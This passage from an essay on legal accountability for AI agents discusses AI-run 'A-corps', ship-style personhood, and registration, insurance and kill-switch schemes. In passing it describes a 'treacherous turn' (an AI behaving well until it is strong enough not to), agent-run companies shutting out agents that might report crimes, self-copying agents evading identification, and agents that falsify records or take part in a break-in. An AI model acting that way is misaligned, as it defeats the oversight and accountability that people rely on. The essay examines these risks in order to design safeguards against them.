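Arbel and colleagues split the problem of finding the right agent to punish into two parts. A "thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human who may be responsible for it. A "thick" identity picks out a lasting agent with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. Thin identity is enough to hold someone financially liable, but it won't deter an agent whose owner can't fully control it.

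They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people own and AI agents run. Unlike Bayern's memberless company, it would always have an identifiable human owner.

1. The owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate that belongs to the A-corp alone.
2. The manager uses the certificate whenever it signs a contract or spends money for the A-corp. Without the certificate, the act has no legal effect on the company.
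3. The manager can give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to buy up to $500 of computing time a day.
4. If the A-corp causes harm, the victim can sue it and a court can take its assets. The owner may also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The court wouldn't have to work out how many agents the A-corp contained. Copying an agent doesn't duplicate its bank balance, so a penalty on the A-corp affects every copy that depends on the A-corp's money.

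The penalty deters these agents only if they act together for the company's benefit. Arbel and colleagues expect the scarcity of money and computing power to bring this about. If a manager gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals, the agent may spend the company's money on something else. Managers therefore have a reason to check the agents they work with, and companies whose managers don't check will tend to run out of money. In the long run, most of the remaining companies will have agents that pursue consistent goals.

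For example, suppose that 500 A-corps check their agents carefully and 500 don't, and that 5% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones fail each year. After ten years, about 299 careful companies and 54 careless ones would be left, so 85% of the survivors would be careful. But about 450 careless companies would have failed, and some might have hurt people first.

Scarcity also selects for companies that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law, so a company that steals without getting caught will do well. Scarcity might produce companies that respond consistently to penalties, but police and courts would still have to detect their crimes and impose those penalties.

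A coherent company could also be more dangerous, because it would lack the internal disagreements that restrain ordinary corporations. An A-corp would have no human staff, and its manager would try to exclude any agent that didn't share its goals, including one that might report a crime. Arbel and colleagues consider a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. An A-corp's growing wealth could make this happen sooner.

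Ships offer an older precedent for acting against a thing when its owner is out of reach. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that a court can arrest a ship, and sell it to pay a claimant if the owner doesn't appear. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can divide, so an agent could be open to sanctions without gaining the right to vote. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it caused harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The comparison with ships is more convincing for the money than for the software, because software, unlike a ship, can be copied elsewhere.

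AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* similarly suggests that a judge could bar a lawbreaking AI from using computing power, but acknowledges that the overall effect of personhood on AI behaviour is unclear.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed companies of this kind in a bill before Congress, and that a similar proposal was made in Delaware in July 2026. They doubt that agents need legal personhood, because existing law can be applied to the people and companies behind them, and they warn that people could use it to avoid liability. For example, an owner might run a risky agent through an A-corp with $1,000 in the bank, let the company go bankrupt after an accident, and start another. Lawmakers would probably need to require A-corps to hold minimum assets or insurance.

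The A-corp extends an old tool, the company, and could restore a person to hold responsible and an effective sanction. It is best suited to contracts and payments, where the other side can ask to see the certificate. It would help less with hacking, since an intruder doesn't need a certificate to break in. Investigators would have to trace the agent's computing power to find the A-corp behind a break-in.

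### Registration and the missing officeholder

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. In an abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, she writes that nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples are the Roman *universitas* (a body such as a town or guild), corporations, Hindu idols, waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) and rivers. A Hindu idol can own a temple's land, but a human manages the land and represents the idol in court. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two human officeholders speak for it.

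The law can find these officeholders, question them, prosecute them and replace them. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without a human but has no legal status, and sometimes there is no officeholder to find. According to Rajagopalan, legal personhood alone would provide a name to put on a lawsuit, but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the agent.

She distinguishes three kinds of deployment:

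- One company builds the agent and puts it to use, as OpenAI did in its July tests.
- One company builds the agent and another puts it to use, and both are known. An airline that uses another company's chatbot is an example.
- Nobody can identify either the developer or the deployer.

Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines on each kind of deployment: agency law, product liability, negligence, strict liability and enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for harm that its activities cause. All five fail when nobody can identify the developer or deployer, because there is no one to hold liable. This criticism of existing law is much narrower than Salib and Goldstein's. It suggests that lawmakers could keep the old doctrines if they made sure that every agent had a responsible person behind it.

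To do this, Rajagopalan proposes six layers of rules, taken from the regulation of aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Existing rules give an idea of how each layer might work.

1. Registration puts the agent and a responsible person on an official list, as governments do with aircraft and their owners.
2. Identification lets others recognise the agent while it is acting. In the United States, most registered drones must broadcast an identifying signal in flight.
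3. Verification checks that the agent matches its registered description, much as an inspector checks an aircraft before certifying it.
4. Financial responsibility ensures that there is money for victims. American haulage firms that carry ordinary freight between states generally need at least $750,000 of insurance.
5. Lifecycle traceability keeps a record of the agent's changes and owners, like the maintenance records that stay with an aircraft when its owner sells it.
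6. Suspension lets a regulator stop the activity. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of the driverless-car company Cruise after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

These layers would once again make someone accountable for the agent and provide a way to stop it. They extend the old tools of licensing and insurance and don't depend on the agent's motives, but they do require the owner to register the agent.

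In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes tiers of registration with benefits meant to persuade owners to register their agents. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds legal protections, including limited liability for the owner. The full tier also requires the owner to post a surety bond, which provides money for claims, and to accept a method of settling disputes set out in a contract that both people and software can read. If an owner abused limited liability, a court could set it aside and make the owner pay.

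Werbach also expects registration to support an insurance market. If 10,000 registered agents of the same kind caused 20 accidents a year, costing an average of $50,000 each, an insurer could work out that it needs to charge $100 per agent, plus its own costs. Without a register, it might know about the accidents but not how many agents there were. Cheaper insurance would encourage more owners to register, which would give insurers better information. Werbach thinks this cycle could sustain itself without a government mandate.

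But a voluntary register would mainly attract owners who were easy to find anyway, because someone who wanted to run an agent anonymously would stay off it. Victims might also recover less than under existing law if, for example, an agent with a $100,000 bond caused $5 million of damage and the owner's liability was limited.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting what unregistered agents can do. An agent might need identification to open a bank account, rent AI chips or order biological materials. Like a number plate, the identifier would show that somebody was responsible for the agent without revealing who, unless there was a good reason to ask the registry. The system would also have to keep track of agents that copy themselves, split or merge. Companies could start using it without new legislation. However, Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without access to banks might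 use cryptocurrency instead.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical standards can confirm that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They would register agents as legal objects tied to identified people or companies, and have software check each action against the relevant laws and contracts as it happens. Cancelling an agent's authority would act as a legal kill switch. Faster checks would help with the shortage of time to respond, but only for registered agents. Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could cause broad economic instability. They cite October 2026 research from Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Such an agent might never need to rent chips from a company that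 asks for identification.

Registration would probably have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, where there was always a company to hold responsible. Identifiers might have helped OpenAI connect its agents to the break-in sooner, but only if the agents had displayed them, and agents that would falsify their own records might not have. OpenAI also had little reason to register agents it believed it had isolated from the internet. A register would be more useful against people who run ordinary agents carelessly, just as number plates help the police trace most drivers even though a bank robber can use a stolen car.
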